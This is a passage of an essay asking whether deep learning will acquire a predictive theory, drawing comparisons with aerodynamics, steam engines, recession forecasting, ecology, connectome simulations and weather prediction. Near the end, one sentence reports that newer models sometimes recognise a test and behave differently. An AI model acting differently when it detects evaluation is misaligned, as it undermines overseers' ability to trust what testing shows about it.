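where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed of the wing through it, and Γ the circulation, a measure of how strong the circular flow is. With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, a speed of 40 metres per second and a circulation of 25 square metres per second, each metre of wing produces 1,200 newtons, enough to hold up about 120 kilograms.

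The English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a circulation theory of lift in the 1890s. The German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta calculated lift forces in 1902, a year before the first flight, and Nikolai Zhukovskii in Russia published a general treatment in 1906. The theory of wing-section lift therefore began before the airplane, but the Wrights did not use it, so the case still supports LeCun's view that inventors can manage without theory.

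An actual wing has ends, and the early calculations treated wings as if they went on forever, as *Lifting Line & Finite Wing Theory* explains. Near each tip, air escapes from the high pressure below to the low pressure above and rolls up into a vortex that trails behind the airplane. The vortices cause extra drag, called induced drag. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Ludwig Prandtl worked on the problem for almost ten years with Albert Betz and Max Munk, and published the result in 1918 and 1919. Prandtl's lifting-line theory let engineers calculate induced drag accurately, and showed that it is smallest when the lift tapers off towards the tips in the shape of an ellipse. In that best case

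Cd = Cl² / (πA)

where Cd and Cl are the induced drag and the lift, each scaled to remove the effects of speed, air density and wing area, and A is the wingspan divided by the wing's average width. At a lift of 0.5, a wing with A equal to 6 has an induced drag of about 0.013. Doubling A halves the drag. A designer could now compare wings that nobody had built and weigh the saving against the extra weight of a longer wing.

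This more useful theory came about 15 years after the first flight, and some places took longer to accept it. British experts resisted the circulation theory for more than a decade, even after finding failings in their own, according to the publisher's description of Bloor's *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*. *Flying* attributes this partly to snobbery, since Lanchester had gone to a technical school and the critics were Cambridge mathematicians. But the theory also had a real gap. It predicted lift well by assuming a circulation, yet its calculations treated air as frictionless, and in frictionless air a circulation can never start if none was there before.

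Circulation theory also fails when a wing tilts too steeply. For a thin, very long wing, it gives a scaled lift of 2π times the sine of the angle to the airflow. At 5 degrees this is about 0.55, close to what a real wing achieves. At 20 degrees it is 2.15. Nothing in the formula indicates a problem, but by then the air has usually separated from the upper surface and much of the lift has gone, which pilots call a stall. Prandtl's 1904 work on the thin layer of air that friction slows near a surface helped explain why separation happens. Predicting the forces after separation is harder. According to a passage on wind turbines from Taylor & Francis, engineers need much skill and experience to construct usable data for blades beyond the stall.

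The lags in these two cases differ too much to predict when a theory of deep learning will arrive. If we count from 2012, when a network called AlexNet set off the current boom, 14 years have passed. Going by Prandtl's example, a theory would be due about now, though the steam engine's longer lag would put it later.

### Gilbert's objection

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, thinks LeCun's comparison fails regardless of the timelines. He told VentureBeat that the engineering LeCun cites "was built atop natural science", so engineers understood the underlying mechanisms. They know what it takes to dam a stream or a river because theory captures the basic dynamics at any size. Gilbert argues that large language models have grown bigger than anyone knows how to investigate, and that their results are no longer tied to the analogy with neurons in the brain that first inspired deep learning.

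This is historically accurate for dams but not for steam engines. Carnot made the same distinction in 1824, writing that machines driven by water, wind or muscle already had a complete theory that covered every case, and that heat engines needed one like it. By then, Newcomen engines had been in use for over a century. Their users knew that the atmosphere has weight and that condensing steam leaves a vacuum, but physicists were still wrong about the nature of heat. Engineers also built bigger machines without waiting for theory, as the record of boiler explosions shows.

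Other items on LeCun's list fit Gilbert's description better. James Clerk Maxwell published the equations that govern radio waves decades before anyone sent a radio message, so information theory was radio's second theory. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The airplane falls in between. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, which sides with LeCun, points out that people built ships for millennia before physicists wrote down the equations of fluid motion in the nineteenth century. Those equations existed by 1903 but were so hard to solve that they gave the Wrights little help, though Prandtl was able to work with them.

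A narrower version of the objection survives, concerning which existing ideas theorists could borrow. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, argues that Sadi Carnot took two essential ideas from his father Lazare's study of ordinary machines. The first was to seek a single theory for every machine, whatever its parts. The second was that the most efficient process is one that can run in reverse. Lazare had shown that machines waste motion when their parts collide, and Sadi looked for the equivalent waste where hot bodies touch cold ones. Norton leaves open whether Sadi would have found his theory without his father's work as a model.

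Deep learning theorists can also borrow from statistics and physics, and they know the rule that updates the weights as exactly as Prandtl knew the equations for air. But much of what a network learns comes from its data, and no equation describes the contents of the internet. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a related point in a May 2023 talk that VentureBeat quoted. Asked about being surprised by ChatGPT after having built it, he replied that OpenAI had built only "a process which builds the thing". By contrast, somebody placed every valve in Newcomen's engine for a reason, even though Newcomen may not have understood heat.

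### A list of successes

LeCun's five examples are also a selected sample. The list consists of machines that preceded their theories, so it excludes any technology that never got one. Even if the machine came first in all five cases, the list would show only the order in which machine and theory arrived when both did. A forecaster needs to know what share of all machines that once worked without a theory later acquired one. The list would be the same if fifteen other technologies had never acquired a theory, and the share must be below one because some useful techniques have never acquired a predictive theory.

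The claim about order also has exceptions. Quanta's column gives the example of satellite navigation, which would drift by about seven miles a day without corrections from general relativity, which Einstein completed decades before the first satellite. Such cases do not count against LeCun's forecast, because a technology that had its theory from the beginning was never in deep learning's situation.

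Alchemy is a more awkward example for both sides. Historians now regard it as a useful precursor to chemistry, according to the same column, so Rahimi's insult could also suggest that a theory of deep learning will follow. Yet alchemy also "overpromised and underdelivered". Chemistry explained the alchemists' results, but also why heating and mixing could never turn lead into gold. A theory of deep learning could likewise show that something people had hoped for, such as a guarantee about behaviour in new situations, is impossible.

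A fair sample would have to come from a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as an exhibition catalogue. Otto's first commercial engine won a grand prize at the Paris Exhibition of 1867, where the judges could not have known which of the machines on show would later have a theory. A researcher could draw a hundred devices and processes at random from that catalogue and remove those whose performance engineers could already calculate. Historians unaware of the study's purpose would then record whether and when each of the rest gained a predictive theory. Any that still lack one would stay in the sample, recorded as having had no theory since 1867.

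Even this would leave hard choices. Thermodynamics covers steam engines, gas engines and refrigerators, so counting each separately would inflate the number of successes. The decades after 1867 were also unusually good for physics, and a second catalogue from, say, the 1930s might give a different rate. The historians would also have to record which property each theory predicted. For the steam engine, they would enter 1850 for efficiency, but they would need a separate entry for the bursting of a particular boiler, with a different date or none.

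## The record of economics, ecology and neuroscience

People cite economics, ecology and neuroscience as discouraging precedents for deep learning, but they seldom say how weak those fields' predictions are. Economists and ecologists have checked many forecasts against what later happened. Neuroscience has few forecasts to check, but two neuroscientists tried the field's standard methods on a machine that engineers already understood.

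### How often economists foresee recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 of them, about 12 percent of the country-years covered. For each, they checked the consensus forecast, an average of the private forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collects every month. In April of the year before the recession, the consensus forecast was for falling output in only 5 of the 153 cases, and in October of that year in 14. The number rose to 84 by April of the recession year and 118 by October.

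The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as well as the private forecasters. Its economists foresaw 6 of the recessions by April of the year before they occurred and 113 by October of the recession year. The economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

In the April before a recession year, forecasters expected growth of about 3 percent on average, which was almost six percentage points too high. The consensus forecast was for a recession only 13 times that far ahead, and 8 of those were false alarms.

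These figures make forecasters look somewhat worse than they are, because An and colleagues picked out the bad years afterwards. The best forecast for the roll of a fair die is 3.5, which is 2.5 too high whenever the die shows one. Similarly, a forecaster who sees a one in four chance of recession may still forecast positive growth. But forecasters also revised their forecasts too slowly. If they had made full use of each month's news, one month's revision would not have helped predict the next. Instead, one cut tended to follow another.

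An and colleagues considered several explanations for why forecasters missed recessions, without settling on one. Economic data arrive late, models may be unable to produce large swings, the shocks that cause recessions may be unpredictable, and a forecaster may lose more from a false alarm than they gain from a correct warning. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis changed the results little. Forecasters also underestimated booms, by about 1.5 percentage points even in December of the boom year. An and colleagues took this as some evidence that the errors come from a lack of information rather than from forecasters' incentives, since a reputation for caution should not stop anyone from predicting good news.

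### An economic theory that works

Economists predict much better when somebody can fix the rules, as in an auction. In 1961, William Vickrey analysed sealed-bid auctions, including one in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to you. If the best rival bid is $80, you pay $80 whether you bid $90 or $120, but if you bid $70, you lose a painting you could have bought for $20 less than it is worth to you. If the best rival bid is $110, you can win only by overpaying. Bidding $100 is therefore never worse than any other bid, whatever the others do.

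In the more familiar kind of auction the winner pays their own bid, so everyone has a reason to bid less than the painting is worth to them. If there are two bidders who are indifferent to risk, and their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, then in theory each should bid half their value. The higher value averages $66.67, so the seller can expect $33.33. Under the other rule the seller receives the lower of the two values, which also averages $33.33. Theory therefore predicts that the two auctions will earn the same on average, despite their different rules.

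People in laboratory experiments follow the theory only roughly, and often bid more than is optimal under it. Economists including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson still used it to help the United States government design its auctions of radio frequencies, which began in 1994, and other countries adopted similar designs. An auction is a small artifact inside a complex system. Its designer sets the rules for who may bid, what bidders see and what they pay, while nobody has comparable control over a national economy.

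### What ecologists can explain

Ecologists often report their success as R², the share of the variation in a set of measurements that a statistical model accounts for. A model with an R² of 1 reproduces every measurement, while one with an R² of 0 does no better than guessing the average each time.

Moller and Jennions (2002), in *How much variance can be explained by ecologists and evolutionary biologists?*, pooled 43 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many earlier studies. On average, the main factor under study explained between 2.5 and 5.4 percent of the variation, depending on the method of calculation. A typical correlation was 0.193, which explains under 4 percent of the variation, and a study needs 207 observations to have a good chance of detecting it. According to Fox (2022), most individual studies in ecology are too small to reliably detect an effect of typical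 size.

In *How Much Variance is Explained by Ecologists?* (2003), Peek, Leffler and colleagues objected to the calculation. They found that models in papers from five journals explained about half of the variation. Their figure is higher mostly because they scored each model on the data of its own study, while Moller and Jennions looked for the effect of one factor across many species and places. Peek and colleagues argued that the lower figure measures how universal the effects of single factors are, not how much ecologists can explain.

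This is a reasonable correction, but a predictive theory has to work on new cases, and a model that explains half the variation in one lake may explain almost none in the next. The lower figure is therefore closer to what a forecaster needs. It isn't a full test, though, because a good theory could combine several factors and explain why their effects differ between lakes.

Explanatory power also seems to have fallen. Low-Décarie, Chivers and Granados (2014), in *Rising complexity and falling explanatory power in ecology*, used a computer program to collect the R² values from more than 18,000 articles in ecological journals. Science World's *Is ecology explaining less and less?* gives the average as about 0.7 in 1980 and just under 0.5 in 2010. Meanwhile, the number of statistical tests in a typical article doubled. Low-Décarie and colleagues suggested that ecologists had already solved the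 easy problems, that the average was approaching its true level, or that journals had changed which results they publish.

The blog *Ecological rants* argued that R² is a poor measure of progress because it describes only a particular set of data. Suppose algae increase with phosphorus in the same way in every lake, and other influences add a random variance of 1. In a sample where differences in phosphorus contribute a variance of 4, R² is 4/5, or 0.8. In a sample of more similar lakes, where phosphorus contributes a variance of 1, R² is 1/2, although the ecologist knows just as much. A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 could therefore come from a change in what ecologists study, so it is weak evidence that they understand less. The post also points out that geologists understand a great deal about the Earth but cannot predict earthquakes.

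### A hundred thousand forecasts for seven lakes

Ecologists avoid these problems when they forecast measurements that nobody has taken yet. The National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON) monitors sites across the United States, and since 2021 anyone has been able to submit forecasts of its data to a challenge. In *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*, Olsson, Carey and colleagues (2025) scored the 100,475 forecasts submitted for seven lakes in 2023. The forecasts covered water temperature and dissolved oxygen for each of the next 30 days. Each included a range of uncertainty, and the scoring rewarded narrow ranges close to the measured values.

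Olsson and colleagues compared every model with a simple baseline that predicts the usual value for that lake on that date. Ten of 29 models beat it for temperature, and 6 of 15 for oxygen. The best temperature model improved the average score by only 0.22°C. Most of the ten lost their advantage between 15 and 25 days ahead, and just one kept it for the whole month. Nine of the ten used air temperature forecasts, so much of their skill came from weather forecasting.

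The successful models did best relative to the baseline at lakes where 2023 was unusual, because the baseline did badly there. The top three simulated physical processes in the lake, which suggests that theory helped, although four other models of this kind did worse than the baseline. The results probably overstate how well ecology can predict, since temperature and oxygen depend heavily on physics and chemistry. People also submitted forecasts of chlorophyll, an indicator of how much algae a lake contains, but Olsson and colleagues had to leave these out because of problems with the data.

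### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Neuroscientists usually can't check an explanation of the brain against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early machines such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, analogous to those of an animal. They could record every transistor at every moment and disable any one of them, which nobody can do with the neurons in a human brain.

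Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead them towards the correct explanation of a microprocessor, which electrical engineering students learn. In that explanation, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The unit that does the arithmetic contains adders, which consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

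| Method | What it showed on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort parts by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Break one part at a time | Some transistors that only one game needs | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Match a part's activity to the image | A few transistors "tuned" to the brightness of the latest pixel | Their link to brightness is very indirect |
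| Look for parts that switch together | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | The parts interact in a very simple way |
| Average the activity over a region | Rhythms much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Infer influence from timing | Registers affect the accumulator (a store for results), but in *Pitfall* not the reverse | Each affects the other |
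| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for 186. A transistor in the last group does some simple job, perhaps inside an adder, that the other two games did not need while starting up. A researcher who knew nothing about computers could easily mistake it for a transistor specific to one game, such as *Donkey Kong*.

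Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a brain is very different from a processor, and warned against generalising too readily. They used fairly basic versions of the methods and simulated only the start of each game. They would have learned more from experiments that made the chip repeat a single operation. Better theories would also have helped, because someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them. But most of the differences between the chip and a brain should have made the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, has only one kind of part and never behaves randomly.

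The result is partly encouraging for forecasters. The chip has a complete explanation that these methods missed, so decades of similar findings about brains don't show that brains lack a compact explanation. The wiring diagram also let people simulate the chip perfectly, so they could predict everything it did without understanding why.

### The worm's wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of all the connections in a nervous system. Biologists published most of the first one in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Decades later, it still predicts poorly how signals travel through the worm.

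Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's connectome predicts signaling between its neurons. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 living worms and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. This gave them measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome and common assumptions about how neurons behave. Pairs with a strong response in the simulation tended to respond more strongly in the worm. Across all pairs, however, the simulation predicted the measured responses worse than guessing the average response every time (R² below zero).

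Randi and colleagues looked for the source of the error. A connectome often doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. When they adjusted these properties to match the measurements, the agreement improved but remained poor. Neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they aren't directly connected to. Mutant worms that lack much of this signalling matched the wiring diagram somewhat better than normal worms did. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

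### Predicting activity in the fly

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, but its connectome has led to better predictions than the worm's. Earlier fly simulations covered about 14 to 15 percent of the fly's neurons and relied on connections guessed from details such as which cells lay close together. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), these simulations had limited power to predict what particular neurons do.

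Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the new map to simulate 127,400 neurons. Each neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The number of synapses, or contact points, between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the other values from earlier research and adjusted only one, the effect of a single synapse.

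Shiu and colleagues then activated 106 types of cell, first in the simulation and then in living flies, to see which would make a fly extend its proboscis to feed. The simulation picked out 11 types, and 10 of them worked in the living flies. So did 4 of the other 95. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. Its success in finding 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm, is more informative. The wiring was also essential, because simulated sugar-sensing neurons always activated the feeding muscle's neuron when the connections were correct, but did so in only 1 of 100 trials after they shuffled the connection strengths.

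The mistakes resemble those in the worm. A cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding in living flies but did almost nothing in the simulation. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that cells need to make certain signalling chemicals, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea depends on chemical signals that the simulation leaves out.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting system with information about what the circuit is for. They built a network of 45,669 neurons with that wiring and used deep learning to train it to detect movement in video. With the wiring fixed, they had only 734 numbers to adjust, instead of over a million. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, but their ten best networks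 together correctly predicted whether cells respond more to light or to dark for all 32 cell types that biologists had already classified this way.

Networks with the right wiring and random settings also predicted this preference well, but they did badly at predicting which direction of movement each cell responds to. The trained networks predicted the direction correctly for the fly's main motion detectors. Knowing the circuit's purpose therefore improved on what the wiring alone could predict, much as knowing about adders would have helped with the chip.

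Researchers have since given simulated flies bodies. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, 许 (2026) reports that a team at the 2026 Society for Neuroscience meeting presented a model connecting the fly's wiring to 96 leg muscles and thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed patterns like those in living flies.

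Realistic walking in a simulation proves little on its own. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked much like a fly, though worms have no legs and the combination has no biological meaning. Hobbyists produced similar illusions after Google and its partners released a map of a male fly's nervous system in September 2026. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the popular demonstrations with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The predictions about individual cells are better evidence, because a flexible network trained to walk could not produce them by accident.

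### Why weather forecasts improved

The atmosphere is a complex system too, and weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained roughly one day of range per decade since about 1980. A six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was a decade ago.

Meteorologists had the equations long before they could use them. In 1904 Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed to forecast the weather by measuring the state of the air and applying the laws of physics. Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand, and in 1922 published a calculation for a day in 1910. He calculated that the pressure at one place in central Europe would rise by 145 millibars in six hours, when the actual pressure had hardly changed. The equations were sound, but small inconsistencies in the starting measurements had caused the huge error. Useful forecasts required electronic computers, which meteorologists first used for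 experimental forecasts in 1950.

Satellites later filled the gaps in measurements over the oceans. Forecasters also learned to combine each new set of observations with their previous forecast, which gives a better estimate of the air's current state than either does alone. They could check their work every day, and a forecasting centre makes thousands of forecasts in ten years, whereas An and colleagues found only 153 recessions in 63 countries over 23 years. The ecologist Brian McGill told Science World that ecology is where weather prediction was a few decades ago. He thinks meteorologists showed good discipline by continuing to make bad forecasts and measure how bad they were. The NEON challenge gives ecologists the same kind of practice, though they don't have equations as reliable as those for air.

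Even with good equations, forecast accuracy has a limit. Suppose small errors double every two days. An error of 1 percent in the starting measurements grows to 16 percent after eight days and 64 percent after twelve. Halving the starting error extends the forecast by only two days. In the real atmosphere the smallest disturbances grow even faster, and detailed forecasts beyond about two weeks are probably impossible.

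Since 2023, neural networks trained on about 40 years of weather records have matched or beaten traditional equation-based forecasting models on many measures. Nobody programs the equations of motion into the networks, so a forecaster can do without equations if the records are good enough. But meteorologists used equation-based models to reconstruct those records from scattered observations, so the networks still benefit from the theory.

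Weather also shows that economics, ecology and neuroscience are a selected sample, just as LeCun's list of machines was. Someone who wanted complex systems to look predictable could choose the weather, or a gas, whose trillions of molecules together follow a simple law relating pressure, volume and temperature. A system can therefore have many interacting parts and still have a predictive theory.

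### Five causes of weak prediction

The contrast with weather forecasting suggests five reasons prediction can be weak. Researchers may not know the equations, may be unable to measure the system well, or may have few experiments they can repeat. Conditions may change so that old results no longer apply, and the subjects may react to the forecast. Economics, ecology and neuroscience each have more than one of these problems, but the most serious one seems to be different in each field.

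Economies are probably hard to predict because people react to policies and forecasts. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships economists estimate under one policy can fail under another, because people change their plans when the policy changes. Governments and central banks react too, so an economic forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome. A central bank that foresees a recession can cut interest rates and may prevent it. The recessions that still happen are then disproportionately the ones nobody foresaw, which may partly explain the poor forecasting record. Late data and the small number of recessions also make forecasting harder. People react in auctions too, but auction theory describes those reactions and the auctioneer keeps the rules fixed.

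The main obstacle for ecologists is that conditions change. In *Ecological Complexity*, Elliott-Graves argues that ecological systems are complex in a special way, because their behaviour varies from place to place and over time. The R² dispute supports this, since models did far better within a study than single factors did across many species and places. Ecologists can repeat an experiment in the same pond, but the result may not hold in another pond, or in the same one after a warm spring.

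Neuroscientists can repeat experiments on thousands of similar flies, and a fly's neurons do not react to predictions about them. The main obstacle to prediction has been measurement. Forecasts of neural activity improved once neuroscientists had the fly's wiring diagram, or connectome, and the remaining errors often involve things it omits. The review *Connectomes* likewise describes simulations based on connectomes as copies of the wiring that run under assumed dynamics, without the chemical changes and learning of a living brain. But better measurement may not bring understanding. Jonas and Kording had every measurement they could want from their chip but lacked a method that could find the adders.

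## Comparing deep learning with each group, feature by feature

The choice between the two groups depends on features more specific than having many interacting parts or being built by people. Weather has many interacting parts and can still be forecast, and people can build a system without having a theory of it. Each of the more specific features matters more for some of the four targets than for others.

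### Known equations and complete records

Deep learning researchers have the equation for training and can record every weight as it changes, which Simon and colleagues consider a great cause for optimism. Economists, by contrast, have no equation for a national economy, and neuroscientists can't record every neuron in a human brain. In this respect deep learning resembles aerodynamics, whose founders knew the equations for air. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, notes that thermodynamics grew out of the study of artificial machines, and takes this as a hint that the methods of physics could suit machine learning.

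Physicists know the equations for turbulence, but they still can't predict where each swirl behind a bridge pier will be an hour from now. Even calculating averages directly from the equations takes a lot of computation, because a simulation has to include the smallest eddies as well as the largest. By the standard estimate, the computation grows roughly with the cube of the flow's speed, so simulating water that moves ten times as fast takes about 1,000 times as much computation. Engineers mostly rely on simplified models with constants fitted to experiments.

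Physicists do have a good theory of some averages in turbulence. In 1941 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov worked out how a flow's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Over a wide middle range of sizes, eddies one eighth as large carry about a quarter as much energy, almost regardless of what stirred the fluid. A formula for a network's average loss could be just as accurate but, like Kolmogorov's formula for a particular eddy, be of little help in predicting a particular reply.

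Unlike the equations for air, the equation for training contains the loss, which depends on every example in the training data. Writing the equation out in full for a large language model would mean including trillions of words of text. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can inspect every training example and still have no simple way to characterise the data as a whole. Known equations are therefore an advantage for predicting training dynamics and aggregate quantities, but they are only part of what a theorist needs.

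### What follows from having built the networks

Potts makes a related argument against the view that explanations of a network must grow more complex as the network does, until they are useless. He writes that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so understanding them should be much easier than understanding living things, a task that doesn't seem to daunt biologists.

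However, people built the training procedure, and training set the weights. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) illustrates the difference with copying. A model that summarises news articles has to copy names it has never seen before. In 2017, engineers gave a network a special mechanism for this. The designers of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, added no such mechanism. They let the network look back at any earlier position in the text, mainly because this ran efficiently on parallel hardware, and the ability to copy emerged from training. An engineer can explain the 2017 network's copying by pointing to the part built for it, but nobody could explain the transformer's copying by pointing to a part until researchers had looked inside trained transformers.

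Trained models can also fail to work as their designers intended. Holtzman and colleagues report that engineers have designed many architectures to use information from far back in a long text, but that the resulting models often don't use it. A part's intended purpose is therefore a poor guide to what it does in a trained model, though it is a good guide in a steam engine.

Determinism is a smaller advantage than it seems. A finished model can give the same output for the same input if engineers fix the random choices it makes when picking words, but fast hardware may still add numbers in a varying order, and rounding makes the order matter. For example, if a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Engineers can remove this variation, but the computation is then slower. Even full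 determinism doesn't make a system easy to explain, since standard methods failed to explain Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, which was perfectly deterministic.

Networks are closed only while they run on inputs that an experimenter has chosen. Once a model takes input from users or web pages, that input depends on things outside the model that nobody has recorded. People also learn what the model responds to and change what they ask, much as they change their economic plans when a government changes its policy. Potts's argument is therefore stronger for a model's internal mechanisms than for its behaviour in new situations.

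### Experiments on finished models

Holtzman and colleagues classify language models as complex systems, but say they are the easiest ones to study. Researchers can store the complete state of a model at every step, repeat an experiment exactly, and change any weight in a copy without affecting the original. A psychologist who repeats a study will almost never get identical results, and can't copy a participant.

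These advantages matter because *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), a post that takes biology and neuroscience as the best reference class for large networks, cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. The project spent years and $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain from its neurons upwards and made little progress towards a causally accurate model. A commenter who had worked in neuroscience thought that mismanagement and inflated goals could explain the failure. The commenter added that if brains were like networks, researchers would have the complete wiring, the learning rule, everything the brain had learned from, and as many identical copies as they wanted. An experiment on a network may involve loading it, making a precise change and looking at thousands of outputs, while the equivalent in neuroscience can involve months of training mice and noisy recordings from a tiny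 fraction of their neurons.

The post's author had already argued that better access would probably bring only a moderate speed-up, because a network's behaviour would still be too complex to predict without running it. Another commenter pointed out that most sciences use simplified models, which work well in unfamiliar conditions in chemistry but badly in ecology. Networks resemble ecosystems in their complexity and chemicals in the reproducibility of experiments on them, and the commenter thought nobody could tell in advance which resemblance would matter more.

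Outsiders lose nearly all of these advantages when a company lets them use a model without releasing its weights, as many companies do. They can't alter the model or be sure it is the same one they tested last week. Holtzman and colleagues note that companies often quietly fix behaviour that someone has exposed, so a test can change the results of later tests. Holtzman and colleagues also listed freedom from observer effects as an advantage, because in 2023 a model had no way of reacting to an experimenter's purpose. Newer models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

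Most researchers cannot afford to repeat the training of the largest models, and sometimes even the company that trained them cannot. Researchers can, however, train small networks hundreds of times with different settings. The ease of experimenting therefore helps them develop a theory of training in small networks and study mechanisms in finished models, but it helps less with a theory of how training shapes the largest models.

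### Many weak interactions

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe complex systems as having countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. They point out that a model's overall behaviour often stays the same after researchers remove entire layers. An engine would stop running without its valves. If single parts of a model matter so little, examining them one at a time won't reveal much, and Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

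Roberts gives a numerical reason why physics is easier. A system with 20 parts has about a million (2²⁰) possible groups of parts, and each group may interact in its own way. Measuring all these interactions would take about as many experiments as there are experiments to predict, so the resulting theory would be no better than a table of results. If parts interact only in pairs, there are just 190 interactions to measure. If the parts stand in a line and affect only their neighbours, there are 19. The laws of physics mostly involve similarly few interactions. A standard network layer has no comparable neighbourhoods, since each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before.

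However, large numbers of weak influences can also make a system more predictable. If each of n independent parts varies by about as much as its own average, their total varies by about 1/√n of its average, or 10 percent for 100 parts and 0.1 percent for a million. This is why the pressure of a gas is steady even though its molecules move erratically.

The post on interpretability quotes the ecologist Beckage and colleagues on why averaging often fails in ecology. A forest's overall mix of species may be roughly predictable, but the tree that will fill a particular gap in the canopy is not, because that depends on the few plants nearby. Beckage and colleagues think most ecosystems have too few parts and too much local interaction for averaging to work well.

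A trained model may contain both situations. Its loss over millions of examples is an average, like the mix of species in a forest. Its answer to a particular question may depend on a small set of features, just as which tree fills a gap in the forest depends on the saplings beneath it. Weak interactions therefore make aggregate quantities easier to predict, but mechanisms and individual replies harder. They are a reason to group deep learning with ecology only when the forecast is about something like the gap, such as an individual reply.

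### Behaviour that people have to discover

Holtzman and colleagues argue that researchers should catalogue what models do before trying to explain how or why. They imagine that a company releases a model that has a completely new architecture, outperforms all existing models, and is too expensive for anyone to retrain. Techniques designed for the old architecture's components would probably fail, but researchers could still test whether the new model repeats itself, how many examples it needs to pick up a task, and whether it copies phrases when it paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues compare looking for mechanisms without such a catalogue to doing organic chemistry with no knowledge of biology, which is possible, but the researcher wouldn't know which of countless compounds to look at.

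Test scores can't replace the catalogue, because they measure how well a model performs without showing how it works. People experimenting with the output of GPT-2, an early language model, discovered that it would summarise an article if they typed "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after it. No benchmark of the time would have revealed this.

This resembles natural history more than engineering, but engineers also begin by cataloguing. The Wright brothers measured the lift of many model wings before they had a useful theory, and the Franklin Institute burst boilers to find out what made them burst. A period of collecting observations can therefore precede either success or long frustration. A catalogue that kept growing for decades without yielding general principles would be better evidence for grouping deep learning with the complex-systems sciences. Holtzman and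 colleagues wrote in 2023 that cataloguing the general behaviours of the models already released would take decades, even if all progress stopped.

They also point out that even if every company published its weights, researchers would still struggle to explain how a model writes a short story, because nobody can explain how anyone writes a short story. People at least agreed that they wanted to explain how much water Newcomen's engine raised for a given amount of coal. Researchers studying how a model behaves in new situations must also decide which aspects of its behaviour to predict.

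### The irregularity of human data

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, gives a reason to doubt that language will ever have an elegant theory. Simple formulas explain much of physics, but sciences that involve people have proved harder to describe this way. One English grammar runs to more than 1,700 pages, and its readers still consider it incomplete. Halevy and colleagues advised their field to stop aiming for extremely elegant theories and to rely on large amounts of data.

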